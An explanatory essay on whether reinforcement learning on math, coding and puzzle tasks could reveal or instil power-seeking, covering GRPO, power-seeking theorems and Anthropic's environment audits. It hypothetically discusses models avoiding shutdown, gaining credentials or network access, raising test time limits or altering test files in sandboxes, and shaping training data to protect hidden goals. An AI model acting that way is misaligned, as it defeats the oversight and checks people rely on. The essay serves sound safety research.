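# Instrumental behaviour and narrow training environments: what math, coding and puzzle tasks can and cannot show

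## Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and the question it raises

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts at a task and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it after a model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. Much of this later training now uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as math problems, coding tests and puzzles.

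Some AI safety researchers have long expected that capable systems with almost any goal will tend to gather resources and influence, and to avoid shutdown. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks seems like a natural place to look for this behaviour because it pushes a model very hard towards one kind of success. Whether the behaviour can be observed there depends on what the tasks let a model do and on some details of how training works.

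### Policies, episodes and rewards

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software draws one. Researchers call this mapping from a situation to probabilities over actions a *policy*. An *episode* is one attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final reward, and the *reward* is the attempt's numerical score. The *environment* consists of the task, the actions open to the model, what those actions can change, and the rule that assigns the reward.

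*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey by Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), describes the simplest version of this training as having one state, the prompt, and one action, a complete piece of text. The episode ends as soon as the model has answered, so nothing it writes changes what it faces next. Training adjusts the model's numerical weights, θ, to maximise J(θ) = E[r(a)], the average reward r over answers a drawn from the policy. The survey contrasts this with agentic environments, in which a model acts over many steps with tools and its actions change a state that later steps depend on.

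### One training step

Many recent training runs use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each one with the others. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI introduced the method in a 2024 paper, *DeepSeekMath*, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

Take the prompt "How many positive divisors does 360 have?", to which the right answer is 24. Suppose the model writes four solutions, each with its own reasoning, and they end in 24, 18, 20 and 36. A program compares each final number with the stored answer and hands out rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The group average is 0.25 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 0.43. Each answer then gets an *advantage*:

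A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The correct answer gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The training procedure then adjusts the weights so that, after that prompt, the tokens of the correct solution become slightly more probable and the tokens of the wrong ones slightly less probable.

Every token in an answer carries the same advantage, so training can make a sound step in a wrong solution less likely and a pointless aside in a correct solution more likely. These errors should mostly cancel out over many prompts. To keep any single answer from changing the policy too much in one step, the full formula clips the ratio of the answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. An optional penalty, the KL term, discourages the model from drifting away from a fixed reference copy.

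Recipes differ on the details. The software company JetBrains, in its *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), drops the KL term, compares each answer with the average of the *other* answers, and does not divide by the standard deviation. With the four answers above, that gives +1 for the correct solution and −0.33 for each wrong one. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all the answers agree. According to the textbook, the drawback of leaving it out is that hard prompts, where only a few of many answers are correct, count for less.

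If all four answers had been wrong, or all four right, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the prompt, because the signal comes entirely from differences in reward between the answers the model produced. JetBrains throws such groups away. Other developers screen for them beforehand. For its model *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA removed prompts that the starting model already answered correctly every time.

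This kind of training can involve millions of attempts. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that went straight from text prediction to reinforcement learning without first imitating worked examples. The run lasted 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Over the run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

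### A math problem, a coding task and a logic puzzle

The divisor question is a fair picture of a math environment. *DeepSeek-R1* used about 26,000 such questions, from exam problems to olympiad level, with prompts that averaged 122 tokens. The answer can be a number, an expression or an equation, and a match with the reference answer earns 1. The team left out proofs because a program cannot easily tell whether they are correct. The accuracy reward covers only the final answer, so a muddled route to 24 earns as much as an elegant one. (R1-Zero also earned a separate reward for putting its reasoning and its answer inside the required tags.)

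In a typical coding task, the prompt describes a programming problem, with limits on the input and a few examples, and the model writes a program. The program then runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, where hidden tests check its correctness and speed. Reward rules vary. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, on problems with up to 50 tests, while JetBrains uses the fraction of tests passed as the reward on its own set of realistic coding tasks.

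Bug-fixing tasks are a less restricted kind of coding environment. The model gets a real software project, a bug report, and a set of tests that currently fail. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes an automated pipeline that makes these tasks from GitHub, the site where programmers share code. It starts with about 450,000 proposed code changes and keeps the 21,336 for which at least one test fails before the human programmer's fix, all the failing tests pass after it, and the fix breaks nothing that worked before. A model usually has to open files and run commands to solve such a task, so "coding" ranges from writing a single answer to something much closer to working as an agent.

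One example of a puzzle task is the game of 24, in which the solver might have to combine 4, 7, 8 and 8 with ordinary arithmetic, using each number once, to make 24. One solution is (7 − 8/8) × 4. A checker only has to confirm that the expression uses the right numbers and equals 24. *DeepSeek-R1* used about 15,000 logic questions, including ciphers and "zebra" puzzles, where the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house. JetBrains took its puzzles from a public library of roughly a hundred generated task types, each with its own checker.

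In a *narrow environment*, a program computes the reward, episodes are short, the model has few kinds of action, and no state persists after an episode ends. Math questions, puzzles and single-answer coding problems are examples.

### Where the name came from, and how much of training it covers

Before 2024, reinforcement learning for language models usually used rewards based on human preferences. People compared pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learned to predict their preferences, and its predictions served as the reward. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) replaced the reward model for some tasks with a *verifiable reward*, which a program computes without a person's or a model's judgment. They named the method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR. In their version, a correct answer earned 10 and anything else earned 0. They trained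 on 29,946 prompts, about half of them math and half instructions with a checkable constraint. They used PPO, an older algorithm that needs an extra network to estimate the reward a partly written answer will earn.

The practice predates the name. Lambert and colleagues cite earlier work that rewarded correct math answers or code that ran properly, and *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the notion to *DeepSeekMath* as well as to *Tülu 3*. Lambert and colleagues' gains were modest, with the smallest Tülu model improving from 84.3% to 87.6% on a set of grade-school word problems. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* showed how far the approach could go when training relied mainly on it. DeepSeek-AI used what it called "rule-based rewards" because, in its experience, large-scale training against a learned reward model encourages reward hacking, where a model gets a high reward in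 a way the designers did not intend.

By late 2026 the method is routine. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded tasks a standard stage of post-training, the training that follows text prediction. Budgets have also grown, and DeepSeek-AI reported in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that its reinforcement learning already cost more than 10% as much as the original text-prediction training.

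Three recipes from 2026 give a breakdown of their tasks: JetBrains's harder mix, for a model that reasons at length before answering; the joint training run in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026); and the specialist runs in *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026).

| Share of prompts | Math | Code | Science and knowledge | Puzzles | Instruction following | Agentic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
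| *Mellum2 Technical Report* | 28% | 22% | 4% | 13% | 21% | 12% |
| *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* | 25% | 22% | 22% | – | 19% | 12% |
| *Turing LLM Post-Training* | 47% | 21% | – | – | 21% | 11% |

Math and code make up about half of the prompts in two mixes and two thirds in the other, while agentic tasks make up about an eighth or a ninth. These prompt counts can understate or overstate the amount of agentic training. The Turing recipe repeats its agent prompts more often, so they account for about 17% of all sampled attempts, and agentic attempts are probably longer too. But part of what JetBrains counts as agentic tool use is a single-step exercise in choosing the right function to call.

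The agentic part also seems to be growing. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single training stage that combines math and code with terminal use, office work, software engineering and web search. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes agentic training that used over 100,000 code tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish comparable breakdowns, but Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of imitation websites for training agents. The table is therefore not a reliable guide to how the most capable models are trained.

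Some developers also train separately on different kinds of task. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek-AI trained separate experts for areas such as mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following, then taught a single model to imitate them all. The math expert's reinforcement learning therefore consists of math, even if the final model is used for other tasks.

### Instrumental convergence

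The worry about power-seeking predates language models. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of many designs would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and preserve their goals unless someone took care to prevent it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that the same means are useful for many different final goals. More money and computing power would help both an agent that wants to prove theorems and an agent that wants to sell shoes, and being switched off would hinder both. Later mathematical work proved versions of this for formal decision problems. An *instrumental action* is one that an agent takes because it helps to reach something else. Here that chiefly means gaining resources, access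 or influence, or avoiding shutdown.

The thesis is about what would be useful to an agent that has goals and can see how to advance them. It leaves open whether a given training process produces such an agent, so people look to training runs for evidence.

### The argument, and the opposite reading

One response to the training record is that there was never much instrumental behaviour to observe. Here an *opportunity* is an instrumental action that the model could actually take in a given episode, and a *disposition* is a tendency to take opportunities when they arise, whether or not any have arisen so far.

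1. Narrow environments offer few opportunities. A model at work on the divisors of 360 has no budget to enlarge and no shutdown to avoid.
2. Training acts only on behaviour that appears and affects reward. If none of the sampled answers contains an attempt to gain access to something, no advantage attaches to such attempts, and the step neither encourages nor discourages them directly.
3. So the absence of instrumental behaviour in such training says little about a model's disposition.

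The conclusion is modest and does not imply that the disposition is present. The premises are also less secure than they look. The first seems most secure for puzzles and least secure for bug-fixing tasks, where the model can run commands on a machine. The second depends heavily on the word "directly", because one set of weights produces all of a model's behaviour, so practice on math could in principle change what the model does in very different settings.

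A sceptic about power-seeking can take the same record as evidence against the theory. Developers have optimised models for reward over many millions of episodes, and the models have become much better at math and code without becoming power-seekers. If a theory leads people to expect trouble from strong optimisation and the trouble does not come, they should trust the theory somewhat less. This argument has some force, because broad warnings about systems that maximise reward did not always exempt math problems, and an exemption added afterwards looks a bit ad hoc.

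The disagreement is about how likely the behaviour was to appear in these tasks if the models had the disposition. If a power-seeking model and a harmless one would write the same solution to the divisor problem, even five million such solutions are no evidence of which kind of model wrote them. But if the coding sandboxes gave models real opportunities to gain something, and the models noticed them and didn't take them, the sceptic has a reasonable argument.

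## What makes an action an opportunity

Suppose a model is fixing a bug in a date-parsing library, in a sandbox where it can read and edit files and run commands. Most actions available to it are ordinary programming. An action counts as an opportunity only if it meets four conditions.

1. The environment carries the action out. A model can write "I am now renting a server" in the middle of a math solution, but nothing connects that sentence to a server.
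2. The effect lasts long enough to matter, either to a later step of the episode or to something after it. If the developer deletes the sandbox at the end of every attempt, notes that the model leaves there for its next attempt are useless.
3. The action widens the model's later options, so that it can reach outcomes it couldn't reach before, or reach them more reliably. Finding an administrator's password does this, and renaming a variable doesn't. Preventing a shutdown also counts, because a shutdown would take away the options the model has.
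4. The model can find the action by exploring, which means it has a realistic chance of producing the action during training.

Whether a model can find an action is a matter of degree. In a run of 5.3 million answers, the size of R1-Zero's, an action with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each answer would appear about five times. If the chance were one in a billion, the action would have about a 0.5% chance of appearing at all during the run. These chances depend on the model as well as the sandbox, so a strong model may have opportunities that a weak one lacks in the same sandbox.

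### Incentive and disposition

The *incentive* is the extra reward the model can expect from taking an opportunity compared with leaving it. Suppose the sandbox has an open internet connection, but fixing the date-parsing bug doesn't require it. The model has an opportunity to download tools or copy files to another machine, but doing so doesn't affect whether the tests pass, so the incentive is zero, or slightly negative if the detour uses up steps. If the fix depended on a package missing from the sandbox, the incentive to use the same connection would be large, so counting open connections doesn't show what training rewards.

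Dispositions are harder to identify, because different dispositions can lead to the same action. Suppose a test suite keeps running out of time, and the model edits the file that sets the time limit. It raises the limit and the tests pass. A model that does this only when a task would otherwise fail would raise the limit here, and so would a model that takes extra computing time whenever it can. To tell them apart, a researcher needs episodes in which extra time is available but wouldn't help with the task. A model that leaves the limit alone may also never have noticed the file, so the *take rate* is defined as the share of *noticed* opportunities that a model takes.

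### POWER and the symmetry argument

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves mathematically that, in environments with a particular structure, keeping options open is the best policy for most goals, in a technical sense of "most".

They worked with Markov decision processes. In their version, an agent moves between a finite number of states, always knows which state it is in, and collects a reward that depends on the state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts: a reward t steps away is worth γ^t times as much as the same reward now. Let V*_R(s, γ) be the most discounted reward that any policy can collect from state s when the reward function is R. The *POWER* of a state is an average of this quantity over many reward functions:

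POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E_R[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward just for being in s. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

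These values depend on how one draws the rewards. If only the dead end ever gives a reward, it has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore asked what holds for most ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states. One action might lead to a small region and another to a larger region that contains a copy of the small one. If a reward function makes the small region the better choice, swapping the rewards of matching states makes the larger region better. Each reward function that favours the small region therefore has its own counterpart that favours the larger one, so those favouring the small region can never be in the majority.

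Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a state the agent can't leave, while staying on leads to many places where the agent could end up. Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of shuffling any reward function's values among the states, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will avoid shutdown.

### Two tiny environments

In the first environment, the agent takes one step to one of k endings and stays there. If the endings' rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each ending is equally likely to be the best, so each action is optimal with probability 1/k. Someone who doesn't know the reward function has no reason to expect one action over another.

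In the second environment, the agent can "stop", which leads to one ending, or "gain access", which leads to a choice of three others. Each of the four endings is the best with probability 1/4, so gaining access is optimal with probability 3/4. The shuffling argument gives the same ratio. If stopping is worth 10 and the other endings are worth 5, 3 and 0, swapping the 10 with any of the other three numbers makes gaining access optimal. So for every reward function under which stopping is optimal, there are three under which gaining access is optimal.

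The figure of 3/4 assumes a patient agent, for which only the final outcome matters. At γ = 0, the agent compares only the two possible next states, "stopped" and "has access". Their rewards are also independent draws, so the probability falls to 1/2. Access is worth having only if the agent has time to use it, so an opportunity needs lasting effects.

A math task with one answer resembles the first environment. When asked about the divisors of 360, the model can answer 24, 18, 20 or 36, but none of these answers leads to further options that would help it pursue another goal. The theorems therefore give no reason to expect power-seeking here, even from a perfect optimiser. A bug-fixing sandbox can be more like the second environment, depending on what the model's commands can access.

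### Decision-makers that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* drops the assumption of optimality, which trained models don't meet. It covers any procedure that takes in a parameter, such as a reward function, and produces a decision. The procedure is *retargetable* from outcomes A to outcomes B if, whenever a parameter setting makes it favour A, some rearrangement of that setting makes it favour B. If n different rearrangements always do this without ever producing the same setting twice, then for any setting, at least n times as many of its rearrangements favour B as favour A.

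Their example is the video game Pac-Man, with a ghost on the player's left. Going left means death, and going right leads to a cherry or an apple. If death is worth 10 and the fruits are worth 5 and 0, death is the best ending, but swapping its value with either fruit's makes survival better. Two assignments of values therefore favour survival for the one that favours death. The result holds for an agent that maximises utility and for one that picks an ending at random, but not for a "stubborn" agent that goes to the ghost whatever the endings are worth.

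Turner and Tadepalli also analysed a simple learner choosing its first move in another game, Montezuma's Revenge. The learner tries five moves, estimates the reward from each and chooses the one with the highest estimate. They found a ratio of at least four to one in favour of the other four moves when comparing them with any single move. The reasoning assumes the learner tries each move at least once, which becomes nearly certain as the number of trials grows.

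Training a language model may well break this assumption. An optimal policy takes the best action by definition, however obscure it is, but a trained model has to come across that action first. If no sampled attempt ever opens a network connection, the reward the developer attaches to doing so has no effect on training, just as changing the reward has no effect on the Pac-Man player who always walks into the ghost.

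### Random rewards and real ones

Developers choose reward functions rather than drawing them at random. In the second environment, a reward of 1 for stopping and 0 for everything else makes stopping optimal, even though most shuffled versions of that reward would favour gaining access. With a verifiable reward, the developer has the checking program and can examine it directly to see whether more access would help a model pass.

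In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes a general version of this objection. The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build the system, a problem Thorstad calls "designer neutrality". Thorstad points out that most ways of shuffling the true moral values of four actions would count against helping an old lady, but that this is no reason to expect a reasonably moral agent to mug her. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

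One reply is that the random draw represents the developer's ignorance about a model's goals, since the developer knows the reward function but not what the model will learn to pursue. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that a highly capable agent may pursue goals it represents internally, and that different rewards would instil different goals. If so, shuffling the rewards would shuffle the goals, and the counting argument could apply again. Thorstad seems right to answer that this conjecture goes well beyond the proofs and needs its own argument.

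Turner has since become one of the theorems' critics. In May 2023 Turner added a note to an earlier blog post, *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments*, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". The note gives three reasons: reward functions are not goals, real policies are not optimal, and the usual role of reward is to supply the updates that change the network. It describes the later work with Tadepalli as more realistic. (Krakovna and Kramar have also extended the theory to trained agents.)

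GRPO fits Turner's description of what reward does. This seriously weakens the theorems as predictions of what a trained model will do. It weakens them much less as descriptions of environments, because a password opens the same files whether or not the model that finds it is maximising anything.

### Counting outcomes

Another objection is that the result depends on how endings are counted. In a modified version of the second environment, the agent can press one of three buttons after stopping, and the environment logs each press. If endings with different logs count as different endings, there are now three endings after stopping and three after gaining access. With random rewards over these endings, the probability that gaining access is optimal drops from 3/4 to 1/2, although the buttons change nothing in the world except the log.

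The same thing happens in any tree with constant branching, where every choice offers b options and no two paths meet. After T steps there are b^T endings, and b^(T−1) of them follow each first action, so no first action has an advantage. Adding a complete log of actions turns any environment with a fixed set of actions into a tree like this. In the same post, Turner accepts the mathematical point that, for random goals defined over complete histories of actions and observations, optimal behaviour looks like "random twitching".

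The usual reply is that hardly anyone would want or build a system that prefers pressing one dead button to another. Realistic goals don't distinguish between the three logged endings, so gaining access is again an advantage. In one of Turner's examples, where dying leads to one final state and surviving to sixteen, goals defined over final states still favour survival. This reply is reasonable, but it makes instrumental convergence partly a claim about which goals an agent is likely to have, which the structure of the environment can't establish by itself.

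Thorstad's "Dreamland" example exploits the same weakness. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep forever and can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Thorstad sees a dilemma in this result. If a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then counting states doesn't predict behaviour, and the argument about shutdown loses its basis. If the agent would choose Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make it safe. A defender can accept that counting states doesn't predict behaviour and count only outcomes that the agent's goals distinguish, but this again requires knowing something about the goals.

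The tree objection is correct for text-only tasks. The state is the text so far, which is a complete log of the model's actions, and every token leaves the same number of possible next tokens except the one that ends the answer, which leaves none. Writing a longer solution is therefore the closest a model can come to keeping its options open in a math task, but this only preserves the chance to write more of the same answer.

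### Having power and pursuing it

Even if access would be useful, it may not be worth the trouble of getting. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives the example of being a billionaire, which would help with many of Gallow's goals but isn't worth the time it would take. Gallow warns that the phrase "the AI will be incentivised to get G" is ambiguous. It could mean that having G would be valuable, or that pursuing G would be rational given what it would take, the risks and the alternatives. The first claim is much easier to establish, but predictions about behaviour need the second.

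In the second environment, suppose rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and gaining access reduces the reward by c. The probability that access is still the better choice is then 3/4 − c + c⁴/4. This is about 65% at c = 0.1 and almost exactly 50% at c = 0.25, so a reduction of a quarter of the reward scale is enough to cancel a three-to-one advantage in endings.

Gallow also describes a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would be irrational for it, because that would delay the milk. Most narrow training tasks are similar. Even when a coding sandbox contains a real opportunity, writing the code is usually the quickest way to get the reward.

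Assuming random desires and perfect rationality, Gallow finds general biases towards leaving less to chance, preserving one's desires and having more choices later, but none towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. The bias towards later choices agrees with the second environment, but having more choices is not the same as having more resources. Turner likewise notes in the post that the theorems don't directly show that money or social influence is useful for most goals.

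*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes "goal realization", the claim that certain things would help many agents achieve their goals, from "goal pursuit", the claim that many agents would actually pursue those things. Thorstad, who also values other people's welfare and the rule of law, would benefit from more money but wouldn't rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it. The argument that AI could be catastrophic needs an even stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad argues that neither the theorems nor the leading informal arguments establish this claim.

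Most of this criticism does not affect the notion of an opportunity. Calling an open network connection an opportunity implies only that it would widen a model's options, not that the model would use it or cause a catastrophe. But Gallow and Thorstad do rule out inferring from an action's usefulness that a capable model would have taken it.

### Options that power cannot rank

Some options do not fit on a single scale of power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) treats an agent's position as the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. One position is more powerful than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. An agent with unknown goals is then more likely to choose the more powerful position. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, any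 agent that cares at all which outcome occurs will choose the larger set, and will accept at least a small sacrifice or risk to get it. This partly answers Gallow, although in real choices an agent usually gives up some possibilities to gain others.

When neither position includes the other, there may be no answer to which one a random agent is likelier to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One power lets the agent rule out a single outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that likes every outcome but one gets an expected utility of 1 from the first power and 5/6 from the second. An agent that likes just one outcome gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. The likelier choice therefore depends on whether the agent's goals are easy or hard to satisfy. Tarsney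 proves that no complete ranking of positions, by power or by anything else, can avoid this problem. Near-absolute power is an important exception, because agents with almost any goals would want to be able to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty.

POWER assigns a number to every state, but only after someone chooses a distribution of rewards. Even then, the action that leads to the state with higher POWER isn't always more likely to be optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a small environment where one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions and the second for two thirds. This can happen because POWER averages how good the best result from a state is, whereas the probability of being optimal depends on how often an action is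 best.

In coding environments, some comparisons between opportunities are easy and others probably have no general answer. A sandbox with an optional network connection gives a model more options than the same sandbox without one, as long as the model can ignore the connection without penalty. Whether an extra hour of computing time is a bigger opportunity than permission to send one email depends on what the model would do with each.

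### Estimating a language agent's empowerment

A measured quantity would be better than a researcher's guess about what widens a model's options. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, offer a candidate. *Empowerment* measures how much an agent's actions influence its future states. Their version is the mutual information between an action a and a later state s*, given the current state s:

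I(a; s* | s) = E[log(P(s* | s, a) / P(s* | s))]

Empowerment is zero if knowing the action doesn't help to predict the future. In the second environment above, an agent that has stopped has no empowerment. An agent that has gained access and picks among its three endings at random has log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.58.

Language agents see long and variable text, so counting states directly doesn't work. Song and colleagues instead record many runs and sample triples of a current observation, an action and a later observation. They convert the text into numerical vectors and train networks to tell the real later observation from ones taken from other runs. One score uses only the current observation, and another also uses the action. The average difference between the two scores, calculated without any measure of task success, estimates how much knowing the action helps predict the later observation.

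In two text-based games where the true values could be computed, estimates of empowerment followed them closely, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. An agent confined by boxes to two squares of a grid had very little empowerment, while one that could push the boxes aside had much more. On WebArena, a set of imitation websites for testing agents, empowerment and task reward rose together on three of the four sites.

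Their most relevant test removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site. The agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and type them in, and the benchmark gave no reward for the login itself. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with one step of memory, logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Entering valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, and invalid attempts scored −0.094 (the approximation can go below zero). The method picked out the moment of gaining access without anyone labelling it. But the shop tasks required the login, so these runs are poor evidence that the agent tends to seek access for its own sake.

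The estimate can also be high for uninteresting reasons. On the imitation Reddit site, the Chinese open-weight model Qwen2.5 went to outside websites, such as the real Reddit, in 40% of its runs. Using this open network connection, which the task did not need, raised the model's empowerment even though it failed at the tasks. It may have gone to the real site because the address was familiar, and nothing in the result suggests that it was seeking wider access. In a customer-service test where every model performed terribly, smaller models scored higher on empowerment because they invented many invalid commands and got a variety of error messages back. Song and colleagues add that the measure does not capture indirect influence over what other agents believe and do.

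The estimate has a more basic limitation as a measure of opportunity, because it depends on what the agent actually does. A connection that no run touches adds nothing to the estimate, however much it would let a model do. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, never logged in to the shop, so an estimate from its runs alone would have missed everything behind the login page. The theoretical maximum over all possible ways of acting would be a better measure, and Song and colleagues compute it for their small games but not for the websites.

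## What math, coding and puzzle environments let a model do

Reading how an environment works also shows what it lets a model do, regardless of what a particular model tries. The table below covers environments that work as their designers intended. Coding has two rows because a model that repairs a software project can do much more than one that writes a single program.

| Environment | What can the model gain? | What persists after the episode? | Whom can it influence? | Does anything resemble shutdown? |
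|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math question | Nothing but the reward | The change to the weights | No one | The limit on answer length |
| Logic puzzle | Nothing but the reward | The change to the weights | No one | The limit on answer length |
| Single-answer coding problem | Running time for its program, up to a fixed limit | The change to the weights | No one | The limits on answer length and running time |
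| Bug-fixing task | Use of the files and commands in the sandbox | The change to the weights, if the developer deletes the sandbox | No one, unless the sandbox has a network connection | The limits on steps and time |

The limits in the last column are a poor proxy for shutdown. A model working on the divisors of 360 ends the episode itself by finishing its answer, and the checker can reward only a finished answer. If the model is still reasoning at the length limit, the software cuts it off and it normally gets no reward. Training therefore encourages the model to end the episode, which is nearly the opposite of encouraging it to avoid shutdown.

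Each answer slightly changes the weights and so affects later versions of the model. A model that understood this could try to answer in ways that protected its goals from training. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, includes this among the possible sources of misalignment: a model with hidden aims might deliberately produce training data that looks harmless. But on a math problem, the answer that looks harmless is the correct one. A model with hidden aims would have no reason to write anything else, so an observer would see no difference.

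### Longer reasoning in DeepSeek-R1

Computation is the only resource a model can use more or less of on a math problem. R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, as it used hundreds or thousands of tokens to check its work and try alternatives. *DeepSeek-R1* also describes a sudden rise in the use of the word "wait" as the model stopped to re-examine a step. DeepSeek-AI did not reward length directly, but longer answers were presumably right more often, so rewarding correct answers was enough to make them longer.

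DeepSeek-AI, not the model, set the limit on answer length, so longer answers alone don't show that the model had learned to acquire computing power. DeepSeek-AI capped each answer at 32,768 tokens and doubled the cap to 65,536 after step 8,200, when both length and accuracy jumped. With 512 answers in each step, doubling the cap raised the maximum output per step from about 16.8 million tokens to 33.6 million. The choice of algorithm probably also affected answer length. According to DeepSeek-AI, the usual form of PPO penalises drift from the reference model at every token, which may hold answer length down, and GRPO applies its penalty differently.

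The growth in reasoning length therefore counts as using a resource, not acquiring one. Each token the model writes leaves it with one fewer before the cap, and it gets the same allowance for the next question whether it used 500 tokens or 30,000 on the last. If the model could edit the file that sets the cap, or start a second copy of itself to share the work, it would gain more computation through its own action and might be able to use it for other purposes.

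A model that writes long answers could also get a higher length cap indirectly, if developers raise the cap because answers keep running into it. But no action within a single episode raises the cap, and the reward in each episode depends only on the answer to that episode's question, so training could produce this result without ever favouring a model that sought it.

### Lemmas and helper functions

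A model asked to count the divisors of 360 will usually factor it first. Since 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, the number of divisors is (3 + 1)(2 + 1)(1 + 1) = 24. The model wasn't asked to factor 360 and does so only because it helps. This is instrumental reasoning in the ordinary sense, as is proving a lemma on the way to a theorem or writing a helper function for a larger program. Training on math and code rewards a great deal of this kind of reasoning.

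The factors of 360 aren't the kind of means that the instrumental convergence thesis is about, because they are useful for little except questions about 360. Finding them might seem to meet the definition of an opportunity, since they make the right answer easier for the model to reach. But an agent that wants to sell shoes could not use these factors, though it could use a password.

In a narrow environment, the helper functions a model writes disappear with everything else when the episode ends. If the sandbox kept a shared library between episodes, the model could build up tools that made many later tasks easier, which would be a real but minor gain in capability.

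Practice at planning could still affect what a model does in other settings. Anthropic mentions the theoretical possibility that rewarding long-range planning and deep reasoning about consequences leads to power-seeking after training, even if every rewarded outcome was harmless. Training could change the model's disposition in this way without the math problems giving it any chance to gain power.

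### Anthropic's audit for power-seeking incentives

Anthropic has tried to check all of its training environments for incentives to seek power. In its risk report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, it described these environments as "generally too narrow" to directly encourage power-seeking to any significant degree. It said it avoids extremely long tasks and tasks that act on the real world, which might encourage power-seeking. It also said it knew of no satisfactory, precise definition of narrowness.

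Anthropic gave another of its models, Claude Opus 4.5, detailed information about how each environment worked and had it score each one from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to encourage power-seeking or the pursuit of broad goals in the outside world. No environment scored above 18. The highest scores went to math problems that used *inoculation prompting*, in which the prompt describes a particular kind of cheating as acceptable so that a model that learns to cheat there is less likely to misbehave elsewhere. The unusual wording of these prompts probably explains the higher scores, because the tasks were still math problems.

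Anthropic repeated the audit for Mythos Preview, with an early version of Mythos Preview as the judge. Again, no environment scored above 18. The judge repeatedly failed to score 0.3% of environments. Staff examined those by hand, along with every environment that scored above 5, and found nothing concerning.

The evaluation group METR looked at the earlier audit with access to some unpublished information. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) reported that the scan failed for 4% of environments, although a basic human check of these substantially reduced METR's uncertainty. METR also thought the judge's instructions should refer more explicitly to what the scoring function encourages.

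The audit provides reasonable evidence about incentives, though a developer that uses its own models as judges may miss faults that those models also miss. It provides much less evidence about opportunities, because the judge had to decide whether gaining resources or influence would help a model get a high reward. A sandbox with an open but unneeded network connection could therefore score close to zero. The audit also concentrated on prompts, goals and reward rules, so it may miss opportunities that exist only because someone set up the machine incorrectly.

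### The environment as built

In a simple coding environment, the model submits a program, and a computer runs it and returns a verdict. The tests, the expected results and the software that records the verdict may all be on the same computer. Whether the model can read or change them depends on file permissions and how carefully the sandbox was built. A model that repairs software has more ways to reach them than a model that submits one program, but even that one program can do whatever the sandbox permits.

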